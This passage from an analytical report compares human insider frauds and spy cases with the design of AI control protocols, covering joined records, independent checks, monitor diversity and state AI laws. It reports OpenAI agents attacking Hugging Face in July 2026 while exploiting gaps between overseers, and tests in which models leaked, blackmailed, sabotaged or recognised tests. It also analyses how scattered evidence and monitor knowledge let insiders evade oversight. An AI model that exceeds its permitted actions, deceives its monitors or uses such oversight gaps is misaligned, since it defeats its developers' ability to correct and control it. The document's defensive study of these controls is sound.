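| BCCI | Scattered evidence, unowned hand-off | Yes, its founder arranged much of it | Yes | Mostly | Auditors' reports of fraud, CIA knowledge of its secret American bank | A draft audit report, with an indictment weeks away |
| Madoff | Shared source | Partly | Partly, through the records he supplied | Mostly, from examiners' questions | Six complaints, two outside replies that found no trades | His confession |
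| Société Générale | Scattered evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | 74 alerts | Accountants' persistence and a call to another bank |
| Hanssen | Coverage gap, scattered evidence | Yes | Yes | Partly, since his searches could miss restricted cases | Security breaches, unexplained cash, unread computer logs | Information from the Russian side |
| Fort Hood | Unowned hand-off, scattered evidence | No sign of it | No sign that he tried | No sign of it | Messages to a radical cleric, colleagues' alarm | The shooting |
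| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Coverage gap, scattered evidence, unowned hand-off | No clear evidence | To a considerable extent | Only when something blocked them | Three sightings by staff in seven weeks | A security alert and a comparison with Hugging Face's records |

### What the overseers did with the warnings

In every case, somebody had noticed a warning sign before the end. These signs are less telling than they seem, because an inquiry that reads every file after a disaster would also find warnings about many innocent people. Société Générale found such warnings when it searched for other traders like Kerviel.

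People tended to drop their concerns once they had a reassuring explanation, whoever had supplied it, and few checked that explanation against an independent record. In the BCCI, Madoff, Société Générale and Hanssen cases, overseers raised at least some of their concerns with the suspect or his associates and accepted the answer. Nobody questioned Hasan, but the officer assessing him decided that his messages were research. OpenAI's on-call staff likewise decided for themselves that the test could continue.

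In the Société Générale, Hanssen and OpenAI agents cases, information from another organisation settled what internal records had left open. BCCI fits this pattern less well, because its own auditor wrote the decisive report, although a prosecutor outside the banking system added pressure. Independent information is not enough on its own, since the SEC ignored the two outside replies in Madoff's case.

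None of the overseers solved a case just by combining records they already held. This is only weak evidence against combining records, because hardly anyone tried it, and the records that the SEC's two offices shared came largely from Madoff himself.

### How strong the evidence of deliberate use is

The evidence that insiders knowingly used the divisions between their overseers varies much more. It is strongest for Hanssen, because the FBI's logs show his searches and he discussed them with investigators. For Kerviel, the evidence is how well his methods fit those divisions at his bank. For BCCI, it is partly inferred from the structure its founder designed. Madoff exploited his examiners' reliance on his records, not the division between their offices.

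There is no evidence that Hasan deliberately used the gaps between his overseers, and no clear evidence that the OpenAI agents did so with theirs. An insider can therefore do serious harm without understanding the gaps. All the good evidence of deliberate use comes from cases involving people, who had years to learn how their overseers worked.

### Accomplices

Larger collections of cases can show whether these patterns are common. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 completed investigations from 143 countries and territories. Almost half of the frauds involved more than one perpetrator.

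| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million |

Accomplices may increase losses by helping a fraudster get past controls that depend on separate people. But a large fraud may also need more people, and the ranges overlap a good deal.

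Median losses were higher when the accomplices were outsiders, at $372,000 for customers and $240,000 for vendors, compared with $200,000 for other employees. One possible reason is that an outside accomplice can corrupt the source an auditor would use to check the insider's story, as Price Waterhouse said BCCI's customers had done. Overseers who rely on outside evidence therefore need a source that the suspect cannot influence.

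Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which has studied insider incidents since 2001, also found that many insiders had accomplices. Its parent, the Software Engineering Institute, told Congress in 2011 that almost half of malicious insiders in financial services had colluded with outsiders and a third had recruited other insiders. A 2012 note from the institute describes criminal groups that used several insiders who knew how to bypass critical processes and often worked in different parts of an organisation. This is the closest the collections come to showing that anyone deliberately used the boundaries between departments, but only 24 cases in the CERT database had ties to organised crime.

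### Missing controls and overridden ones

Many of the frauds in ACFE's survey had simpler causes than a failure between teams. Examiners attributed a third of the frauds mainly to a lack of internal controls, 19 percent to someone overriding existing controls, and 18 percent to a lack of management review. They attributed only 2 percent to unclear lines of authority, the category closest to a hand-off that no team was responsible for.

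Those answers suggest that ordinary coverage gaps deserve attention before subtler problems. But they provide little information about scattered evidence, because each examiner named one main weakness and no category covered several monitors failing to combine what they knew. An examiner might have attributed a case like Kerviel's to poor management review.

Losses were also larger when insiders had more authority or longer service. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost a median of $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees. People with more than ten years' service caused a median loss of $200,000, four times that of people in their first year. Long service gives insiders time to learn where oversight is weak, but it also tends to bring more authority and access, and ACFE's figures do not separate these effects.

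### How organisations find out

Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, internal audit 15 percent, management review 13 percent, and automated monitoring 3 percent.

About a third of the tips came from customers, vendors and others outside the organisation. Those tips uncovered roughly 15 percent of all cases, about as many as internal auditors found. The survey is therefore evidence that outside information is valuable, but employees supplied more than half of the tips, so colleagues matter more than they appear to in the six large cases.

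An outside checker may not have independent information. External auditors examined the accounts of 83 percent of the victims but first detected only 2 percent of the frauds. Finding fraud is not the main purpose of such audits, so these figures are not a fair test of the auditors' skill, but they do show that a company should infer little about fraud from a clean audit.

Warning signs were also common. In 84 percent of cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one behaviour that ACFE treats as a red flag, such as living beyond their means or being unusually close to a vendor. About 45 percent had a problem at work, such as a poor evaluation or fear of losing their job. But ACFE has no comparable figures for honest employees, many of whom also have money troubles or get poor evaluations, so nobody can tell how many innocent people a search for these signs would flag.

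### The case for putting records together

The seventh edition of Carnegie Mellon's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents. It recommends combining records from across an organisation and lists 40 kinds that could help. Twenty-five are technical, such as email and printer logs, and the rest include travel reports and disciplinary records.

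One of their examples involves only two records. A computer log shows an employee signing in at an office workstation, but the door records show that the employee has not entered the building. Neither record is suspicious on its own, but comparing them makes it look as though someone else is using the account.

Malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving, so Gardner and colleagues want the personnel department to report every resignation to the insider-risk team, which would arrange a review of the person's recent computer activity. The review would combine the personnel department's knowledge of who is leaving with the security staff's view of what that person has copied.

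One of the real cases described by Gardner and colleagues closely resembles Société Générale, where the evidence was also scattered. An employee disabled antivirus software, installed malicious software, got into her supervisor's computer and planted destructive code on an important server. Her organisation treated the events as isolated and responded to none of them. Gardner and colleagues believe that a system linking the events would have raised an urgent alert. This is plausible, but they made that judgment knowing what she had done, and they acknowledge elsewhere that false alarms are a problem for such systems.

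Practitioners are often enthusiastic about combining records too. Clemente and Seetharaman (2023), in *Adapt or Die*, argue that a sensitive printout is much more significant when considered alongside a record of the employee's foreign contacts or plans to start a rival company. They give no data on how often that combination would point to an innocent person.

### When nobody reports the problem

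*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) lists failure to share information across parts of an organisation among the common mistakes. It also cites a study of computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the insiders had already worried supervisors or colleagues.

But they give poor information sharing as only one of five reasons officials failed to act on the warnings about Hasan. The army's procedure for removing an officer was cumbersome, its evaluations left out the damaging details, and colleagues expected him to move to another base soon. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his political statements would look discriminatory. A shared database would not have removed the other four reasons.

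In another of their cases, Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, before his arrest in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and spoke of holy war, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported it, although the rules required them to. Combining the five plants' files would not have helped unless someone had first recorded these remarks.

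Bunn and Sagan also warn that monitors may be the insiders. In one database, guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This supports Sagan's earlier argument that adding guards introduces a risk, although the guards may have had more opportunity to steal than other employees.

### The cases that are missing

How a collection gathers its cases strongly affects what it seems to show. Accomplices took part in 49 percent of ACFE's cases, but in only about 10 percent of the crimes in a database that Bunn and Sagan cite. The two collections covered different types of crime and also gathered their cases differently. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, which favours frauds with accomplices because those tend to be larger.

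Suppose that 20 percent of all frauds involve accomplices, and that a fraud with accomplices is four times as likely as a solo one to be an examiner's largest. Out of every ten frauds, the two with accomplices would be reported as often as the other eight combined. Half of the reported cases would then involve accomplices, close to ACFE's actual figure, even though only 20 percent of all frauds did.

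Court records leave out many cases that organisations know about. The CERT collection that Gardner and colleagues use contains only incidents in which a court convicted someone or found them liable. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) also excludes cases that a court dismissed or the parties settled. In ACFE's survey, organisations referred 54 percent of frauds to law enforcement, and 72 percent of those referrals led to a guilty plea or conviction. So about 39 percent of the frauds that examiners had solved led to a criminal conviction. Civil judgments would add some cases, but fear of bad publicity keeps others out of court.

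Public inquiries are more selective still, because governments and companies usually commission them after disasters. They rarely investigate an insider whom a colleague stopped on the first day, so they overstate how often gaps between overseers defeat the whole system. They also miss anyone who exploited a gap without being noticed, so they understate how often people exploit gaps deliberately, and nobody knows which error is larger.

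A made-up example shows how far apart the estimates could be. Suppose that 30 of 100 insider frauds exploit a gap between monitors. Organisations discover 6 of those 30 (20 percent) and 42 of the other 70 (60 percent). In a database of discovered frauds, the share that exploited a gap would then be 12.5 percent, compared with the true 30 percent. Now suppose that frauds exploiting a gap do more damage, so governments hold inquiries into 3 of the 6 discovered cases that exploited a gap but only 3 of the 42 that did not. A reader of the inquiries would conclude that half of all frauds exploited a gap.

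It is also unclear how many organisations have similar gaps and suffer no disaster. If the gaps made no difference and 90 percent of organisations had them, an investigator who picked six disasters at random would have a 53 percent chance of finding gaps in all six (0.9⁶). If only half had them, the chance would be under 2 percent, and finding gaps in all six would be striking. But the six cases in the table are well known partly for their divided oversight, so they are not a random sample even of disasters.

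The evidence therefore cannot support a percentage estimate of how often gaps between overseers matter, but it does establish that they can allow great harm and that some insiders have knowingly used them. Comparisons within a single case, such as the reruns of the Madoff examinations with independent records, are more useful for judging causes because they test what a different check would have revealed, though they also do not show how common such failures are.

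Collecting reports of minor incidents would fill part of the gap. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear operators routinely share analyses of safety incidents, while nuclear security had nothing comparable in 2014. Even a complete archive of known incidents would leave out the insiders nobody noticed. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own evidence, which covers only incidents that someone detected and could investigate properly.

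### Legal limits on combining records about people

Organisations cannot always combine personnel and security records, even when it would help. EU data protection law restricts how they use personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they collected it for. Gardner and colleagues warn that this can affect records from outside the computer department, such as personnel files. The law also requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need, so gathering all 40 kinds of record in case they prove useful is risky.

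Sharing information about employees between employers raises other problems. *Legal Hurdles to Insider Threat Information Sharing* (2020), from INSA, an American intelligence and security association, discusses claims for defamation, discrimination and wrongful dismissal. Competitors who exchange such information may also break antitrust law if the exchange amounts to an agreement not to hire the people concerned. American contractors face less legal risk when they report documented security concerns about cleared staff to the government, as the rules require.

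INSA thinks fear of lawsuits has made companies more cautious than the law demands. Most contributors worked for companies and research organisations, some of which would gain from receiving more government information, so they had an interest in looser rules. But staying silent also carries legal risk. After Aaron Alexis, a contractor, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, a court let victims and their families pursue claims that his employers had been negligent in retaining and supervising him. The Defense Department's review had found little of concern in the individual reports about him, but a disturbing pattern when it put them together.

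ACFE's figures suggest that sharing disciplinary records between employers would help in relatively few frauds. About 14 percent of perpetrators had already been punished or dismissed for fraud, just under half of them by a previous employer. Even perfect sharing would therefore have revealed a previous employer's discipline for only about 6 percent of all perpetrators. About 9 percent had already been disciplined for fraud by the organisation they went on to defraud, which didn't need another employer's records to know about it.

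## What follows for AI control protocols

How much the human cases can teach the designers of AI control protocols depends on how closely a misaligned model resembles a dishonest employee.

### How closely models resemble human insiders

In their memorandum on misaligned AI as an insider risk, Pistillo and colleagues call this risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They rely on the official definitions, which require access and damage but not bad intent. Models increasingly have that access, as the US military runs them on classified networks and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have also taken actions the definitions cover, including leaks, blackmail and sabotage.

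Insider-risk programmes have good reason to include models. A leaked file does the same damage whether a clerk or a model leaked it, but most of the official frameworks refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

The argument is a poorer guide to how an organisation should oversee a model, because two insiders who can do the same damage may need different controls, for example if their motives differ. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which examined a safety argument for the fictional company RobotCorp, notes that some of the dangers of scheming may never arise if a model has no motivation. RobotCorp avoids the question of motive by assuming that the model is misaligned and assessing whether monitoring and other controls would cope. This assumption is sensible for a control protocol, since nobody can yet read a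 model's motives reliably, but it leaves open how likely the harm is.

The same study found that RobotCorp had not considered a model that helps an outsider get into the company's systems. People and models can also cause harm together, sometimes without knowing it. A combined record about a model therefore needs to cover the people who gave it instructions, or it may miss some of the evidence.

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to take the measures it already uses for staff with security clearances and adapt them for AI models. Some of these measures would work much better than others.

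| Measure for people | Nearest equivalent for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting before access | Tests in conditions like those of the job | Partly, since a developer can repeat the tests but the model may recognise them |
| Continuous vetting | New tests after each update, and searches of old logs | Well |
| Monitoring of activity on classified networks | Monitoring of actions and written reasoning | Well, if the logs are complete |
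| Early intervention with someone who may do harm | Retraining | Uncertain, since behaviour may improve while the underlying goal stays the same |
| Withdrawal of access | Withdrawal of the model | Technically easy but often very expensive |

The last row may cause the most trouble. Copies of a model share the same training, so a good reason to distrust one is usually a reason to distrust them all. Suspending an employee costs an employer one person's work, but a developer that suspends a model may lose the work of thousands of copies. Staff will therefore feel strong pressure to find a reassuring explanation. The memorandum recommends defining in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, which would at least spare staff from inventing the standard during an incident.

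### What is harder and what is easier with AI

Any rule that requires two approvals is weaker when the approvers are copies of the same model. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a given approver would approve sabotage. If an organisation picks two people independently, the chance that both would approve it is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If it uses two copies of one model, and the model's training determines whether it would approve, the chance stays at one in 100. Real copies fall between these two cases, since many of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face but some refused.

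Models also do far more work than people, and faster. If each of 30,000 agents completed ten tasks a day, a harmful act that occurred in one task in 100,000 would happen three times a day. Kerviel's 74 alerts accumulated over about 19 months, so departments that met even once a month might have connected some of them. But OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in less than a week. Developers therefore need AI monitors to keep up, but similar models tend to make the same mistakes, and a monitor may even be a copy of the model it is monitoring.

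On the other hand, a developer can record everything a model does on the company's own systems, and usually its written reasoning. That reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but no bank has anything comparable for its traders.

A developer can also recreate the situation in which a model did something odd, then run the model again, changing one detail at a time. If 3,000 runs produce no harmful act, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful acts in those conditions is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs, which is feasible with a model but not with a person. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently.

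Limits on memory and communication are promising because they remove some of what an insider needs. Kerviel learned over years which explanations his controllers would accept. A model that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can't learn that way, and its developer can choose what it reads and where it can act. These limits have to cover more than the model itself, though, because agents can leave files for later agents to find, and training can pass lessons from one version to the next.

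A developer gets these advantages only by using them, which OpenAI did not do before the July attack.

### Combining the evidence but not the power

At both Société Générale and OpenAI, several people saw signs of trouble, but nobody was responsible for comparing them. A developer could assign one person or small team to keep a combined record of such signs for each model and each important task. Both kinds of record are needed, because records organised only by model would have split the evidence from 19 July, when agents running on one OpenAI model used material that agents running on another had left.

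The record's owner would compare every new concern with the earlier ones, which would take skilled staff away from other safety work. The owner could still have all the evidence and miss the pattern, as the FBI security officer did for three months with two warnings about Leandro Aragoncillo. Having an owner makes it more likely that someone will connect scattered evidence, but it may help little if that person is tired or overloaded.

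The owner should be able to read all the evidence about a model, but not edit it or approve the model's work. Someone who could do all three would have power similar to Nick Leeson's at Barings, which let him both trade and keep the records of his trades. The drawback of separating these powers is that, in an emergency, the person who knows most has to persuade someone else to act.

A developer can reduce that drawback by making it easier to stop a task than to restart it. Any monitor could pause a task, while resuming it would take two people from different teams. This might make interruptions too easy, and a misaligned AI monitor could obstruct useful work by pausing it. The developer would need to track who paused which tasks and how often each monitor's pauses were justified, and might let AI monitors pause only certain kinds of task.

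### Checking the model's own account

Combining records helps little if they all come from the insider being checked. The SEC's New York office had the Washington office's entire file on Madoff and still missed his fraud. A control protocol should therefore include at least one check based on evidence that the model did not produce and cannot change. For example, a separate system could log network traffic, or a reviewer could ask the person who requested the work what they wanted.

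This principle has the best evidence of any here, from Société Générale, the FBI, OpenAI and the rerun of the Madoff examinations. But separate recording systems are expensive to build and protect, and for much of a model's work there is no independent source to check it against. A log can show which files a model opened, but not whether its advice about a research plan was honest. Reviewers would have to redo a sample of that work, perhaps without seeing the model's answer first.

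The same reasoning applies to closing alerts. Société Générale's controllers often closed them on Kerviel's word. For a serious alert about a model, staff could investigate the model's explanation and close the alert only if they have independent evidence and a second team agrees.

No developer could staff this for every alert. If a second team spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag in a week, it would need almost 17,000 hours, or more than 400 full-time staff. Four people could handle the most serious 1 percent. But when evidence is scattered, each alert looks minor and would fall outside that 1 percent. Several minor alerts about the same task should therefore count as one serious alert, which is possible only if someone keeps a joined record.

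The second team should also see the evidence before it sees the first team's conclusion. Otherwise, its check may be no more independent than the Sydney nurses' checks were.

Similar monitors can make the same errors, so a second monitor is most useful if it differs in kind from the first. For example, one program might read the model's reasoning, a simple rule might check whether the model uses any system outside its task, and a person might read a random sample of transcripts. Each needs its own upkeep and expertise. A different kind of monitor may also be worse than the first, so the developer should keep a weak monitor only if it catches known cases that the others miss.

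### Settling disagreements

The two task forces in the Hasan case could each believe they had done their duty because nobody had to choose between their views. A developer could name one person for each high-stakes use of a model to decide when teams disagree, with a deputy to fill in and a deadline for each decision. If the deadline passes without a decision, the work would stay paused.

This takes up senior people's time, and it lets one person overrule a correct warning. That person may also want the model released, much as the Bank of England wanted BCCI to survive. The decision-maker should therefore not run the project. A team that loses the argument should be able to put its reasons in the joined record and take them to the board or an outside assessor.

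### What a model should know about its monitors

Hanssen learned about the search for a spy from the FBI's own files. A model could likewise learn about its monitors from documents it reads during a task or from its training data, so a developer could keep detailed descriptions of the monitors out of both. That would be inconvenient because staff increasingly use models to build and repair monitoring software, which requires those descriptions.

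A more serious objection is that secret defences escape criticism. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Random selection partly answers this objection, because a developer can publish the rule without revealing which tasks reviewers will examine. If reviewers examine 5 percent of tasks at random, a model that misbehaves in 20 tasks has a 64 percent chance of having at least one of them examined, even if it knows the rule. The reviewers must still recognise the misbehaviour.

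### Exercises that cross team boundaries

Testing monitors one at a time cannot show what happens to an alert after it leaves the team that raised it. A developer could invent a harmless case, give each of three teams one part of the evidence, and record whether anyone puts the parts together, how long it takes, and who makes the decision.

The case for such exercises rests mostly on analogy with the fake weapons in airport X-rays and the mock attacks on nuclear sites. The exercises also take time away from real alerts, and staff who have been through several may mistake a real incident for another exercise. People are likely to cooperate better than usual if the developer announces an exercise, but an unannounced one requires someone outside the teams who knows which cases are invented and is ready to say so. Even a successful exercise shows only that the teams can handle the kind of case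 its designers thought of.

### A software change that three teams see in part

Suppose a manager asks a model to speed up the program that produces a weekly report. The model proposes a change and writes a summary of it. The code reviewers find that the change works but is longer than they expected. The team that controls access receives a request for the program to read a second database. The monitoring team gets a low-priority alert because the change goes beyond the written task. In its summary, the model explains all three oddities by saying that the report runs faster with the second database.

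| | Divided review | Joined review |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | Each team sees its own part and the model's summary | One owner also sees all three parts together |
| Who asks whether the program needs the database | Each team assumes another has asked | The record's owner |
| Where the answer comes from | The model's summary | The manager, and a trial of the program without the extra access |
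| Who can stop the change | Each team, if it finds a fault in its own part | Each team, on the strength of the combined evidence |
| Who settles a disagreement | Nobody in particular | A named person outside the project |
| What remains afterwards | Three closed alerts or requests in three systems | One entry that staff can compare with later concerns |

Divided review can let the company approve access that nobody has justified, even if every team does its own job properly. With joined review, the owner asks the manager about the access. The manager may reply that the team agreed on the second database in a meeting and forgot to write it down, in which case the company has lost perhaps an hour.

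If the manager knows nothing about the database, the owner can have the model repeat the task 20 times in a test environment. A request that appears in only one run deserves a closer look. If the request appears in all 20, the task may need the database, but a misaligned model could also ask for it every time. The trial without the extra access is better evidence because it shows whether the program needs the database, whatever the model's reasons for asking.

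An hour per change is too much for a company whose models propose thousands of changes, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to examine. Suppose the models propose 10,000 harmless changes a week, and each of the three teams independently notices something odd in 5 percent of them. The owner would examine about 1,430 changes a week if one team's suspicion were enough, and about 73 if at least two teams had to find a change odd. The second number would be higher in practice, since a large or unusual change tends to look odd to every team. The two-team rule also misses a harmful change when a single team holds all the evidence, so each team must still be able to raise a serious alarm by itself.

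### The central record as a target

A joined record is useful to an intruder for the same reasons it is useful to its owner. Anyone who can read it learns what each monitor looks for and which concerns remain open. Those are two of the three things an insider needs to exploit a gap deliberately. An intruder who can also alter the record can mislead every team that relies on it. And if the teams trust the record so much that they stop monitoring for themselves, one mistake in it affects them all. Keeping the evidence in separate compartments avoids these dangers but leaves it scattered, as the FBI found when it tried to balance sharing with secrecy.

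The conflict is sharper with AI because a developer will probably need models to read so much material, and each of those models is a potential insider. As with Sagan's guards, each added human reader raises the risk. If each of 100 readers independently has a 1 percent chance of misusing the record in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. A hundred copies of the same model behave more like a single reader, so the chance that any of them misuses the record may stay close to 1 percent, but if one does, the others probably will too.

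Several arrangements would make the conflict less severe. The simplest is for each team to keep its own evidence and for the central record to be an index that lists only which team has raised a concern about which model and task. An intruder who reads the index would learn that a concern exists but get little of the evidence, and damaging the index would not destroy the originals. The drawback is that the originals may disappear before anyone asks for them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, warns that information about what led to an incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Teams would therefore have to keep everything for a fixed period.

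The owner could then bring the full evidence together only when at least one team reports a concern above an agreed level. In the nine-bank example, a similar rule kept almost all the benefit of pooling while exposing far fewer customers. The rule fails when no team's concern exceeds the agreed level, so that level has to be fairly low.

To protect the record against tampering, the developer could let teams add entries but not change or delete them, and give a second copy to a team that runs none of the monitors. Comparing the copies would reveal changes but not who had read the record, so someone outside the group of readers should also review who has looked at what, which nobody did with Hanssen's searches.

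Models that help read the record could see one case at a time, with no memory of other cases and no way to send messages elsewhere. No model should read a file about itself or closely related models, and the developer should keep the whole record out of its training data. These restrictions will make the models less useful because they won't be able to notice patterns across cases. People, or simple programs that count matching entries, would have to look for those patterns.

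Outside evaluations may also leave a gap in even a very thorough joined record. Under the code, a developer that signs must not store or analyse independent evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. This keeps developers from learning the tests in advance or training models to pass them. Evaluators could keep their own logs and agree beforehand what kind of event would oblige them to hand these over.

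An index backed by protected original records seems better than a complete central store or fully separate files. It gives an intruder less to steal than a central store, and it lets a team discover that others are worried about the same model. However, the argument for it comes from banks and intelligence agencies. AI agents can do so much in a day that a developer might find it takes too long to assemble the evidence after each concern is raised.

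### What current rules require

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have adopted rules relevant to how developers divide oversight. California's law appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. The other state laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act.

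| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Responsibility inside the company | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The company chooses and describes its own arrangements | It must describe how it uses third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | As in California, plus three named contacts for officials | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | As in California, but an auditor assesses the arrangements | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
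| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | An executive who does not run research or products monitors the risk | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions |

The three states' laws use much the same wording, partly because New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Each requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight, and must describe the internal governance used to implement it. None of the four rules requires anyone to keep a joined record.

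The EU code comes closest to identifying the problem. It lists models as possible insider threats and says developers should track relevant information before an incident happens, because they may not be able to reconstruct it later. Their incident reports should include patterns of near misses. But the code also lets developers keep some documentation in different places and compile it only when the EU's AI Office asks. Storing records separately would work with an index, provided that the developer maintains one.

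A developer can satisfy the code's rule on responsibilities by following a model arrangement. The executives who run research or products remain responsible for managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. An executive who runs neither monitors the risks, and a board committee oversees the process. The executives managing the risks know the systems best, but they also have the most to lose from a long pause. The monitoring executive therefore needs the power to challenge them, but the code mentions the freedom to challenge decisions only as one possible sign of a healthy culture.

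Scattered evidence also makes the reporting deadlines uncertain. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so they might never begin if a company never puts its evidence together. Illinois and New York count from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If three teams each know a third of those facts, a regulator could argue that the company already knows enough, and the company could reply that nobody in it held the belief. The laws do not settle the point, but the Illinois and New York wording gives developers more reason than California's does to compare what their teams know.

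All three state laws treat a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident. They exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it, and the behaviour must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Three minor alerts spread across three teams would rarely meet that standard. It is also unclear how the exclusion would apply to something like the July attack, because the test the agents were taking was designed to measure their skill at exploiting software, not to provoke deception.

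Developers must also send the states summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The California State Assembly notes that lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The states also restrict which officials may see the summaries. This secrecy protects sensitive details but makes it harder for authorities to compare what they know. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, while California and Illinois expressly provide for sharing incident reports but not the summaries.

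This is still a better arrangement than the one used to supervise BCCI, because each state can receive a report on a whole incident instead of one part of it. The weakness is that all the reports come from the developer, so several regulators may be relying on the same source.

Illinois has gone furthest to correct this. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and must receive all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls and whether the company has given senior staff the responsibility and power to apply them. An auditor could use that requirement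 to ask who compares alerts from the separate oversight teams and who decides when the teams disagree.

But the audit checks compliance with the law's requirements, and a company can comply with a framework that leaves its evidence scattered. The states could achieve more through the frameworks themselves, because a developer must follow what it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to keep a joined record with a named owner, failing to keep one breaks the law. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The fine may also encourage lawyers to keep the promises vague, although New York requires developers to describe their arrangements "in detail".
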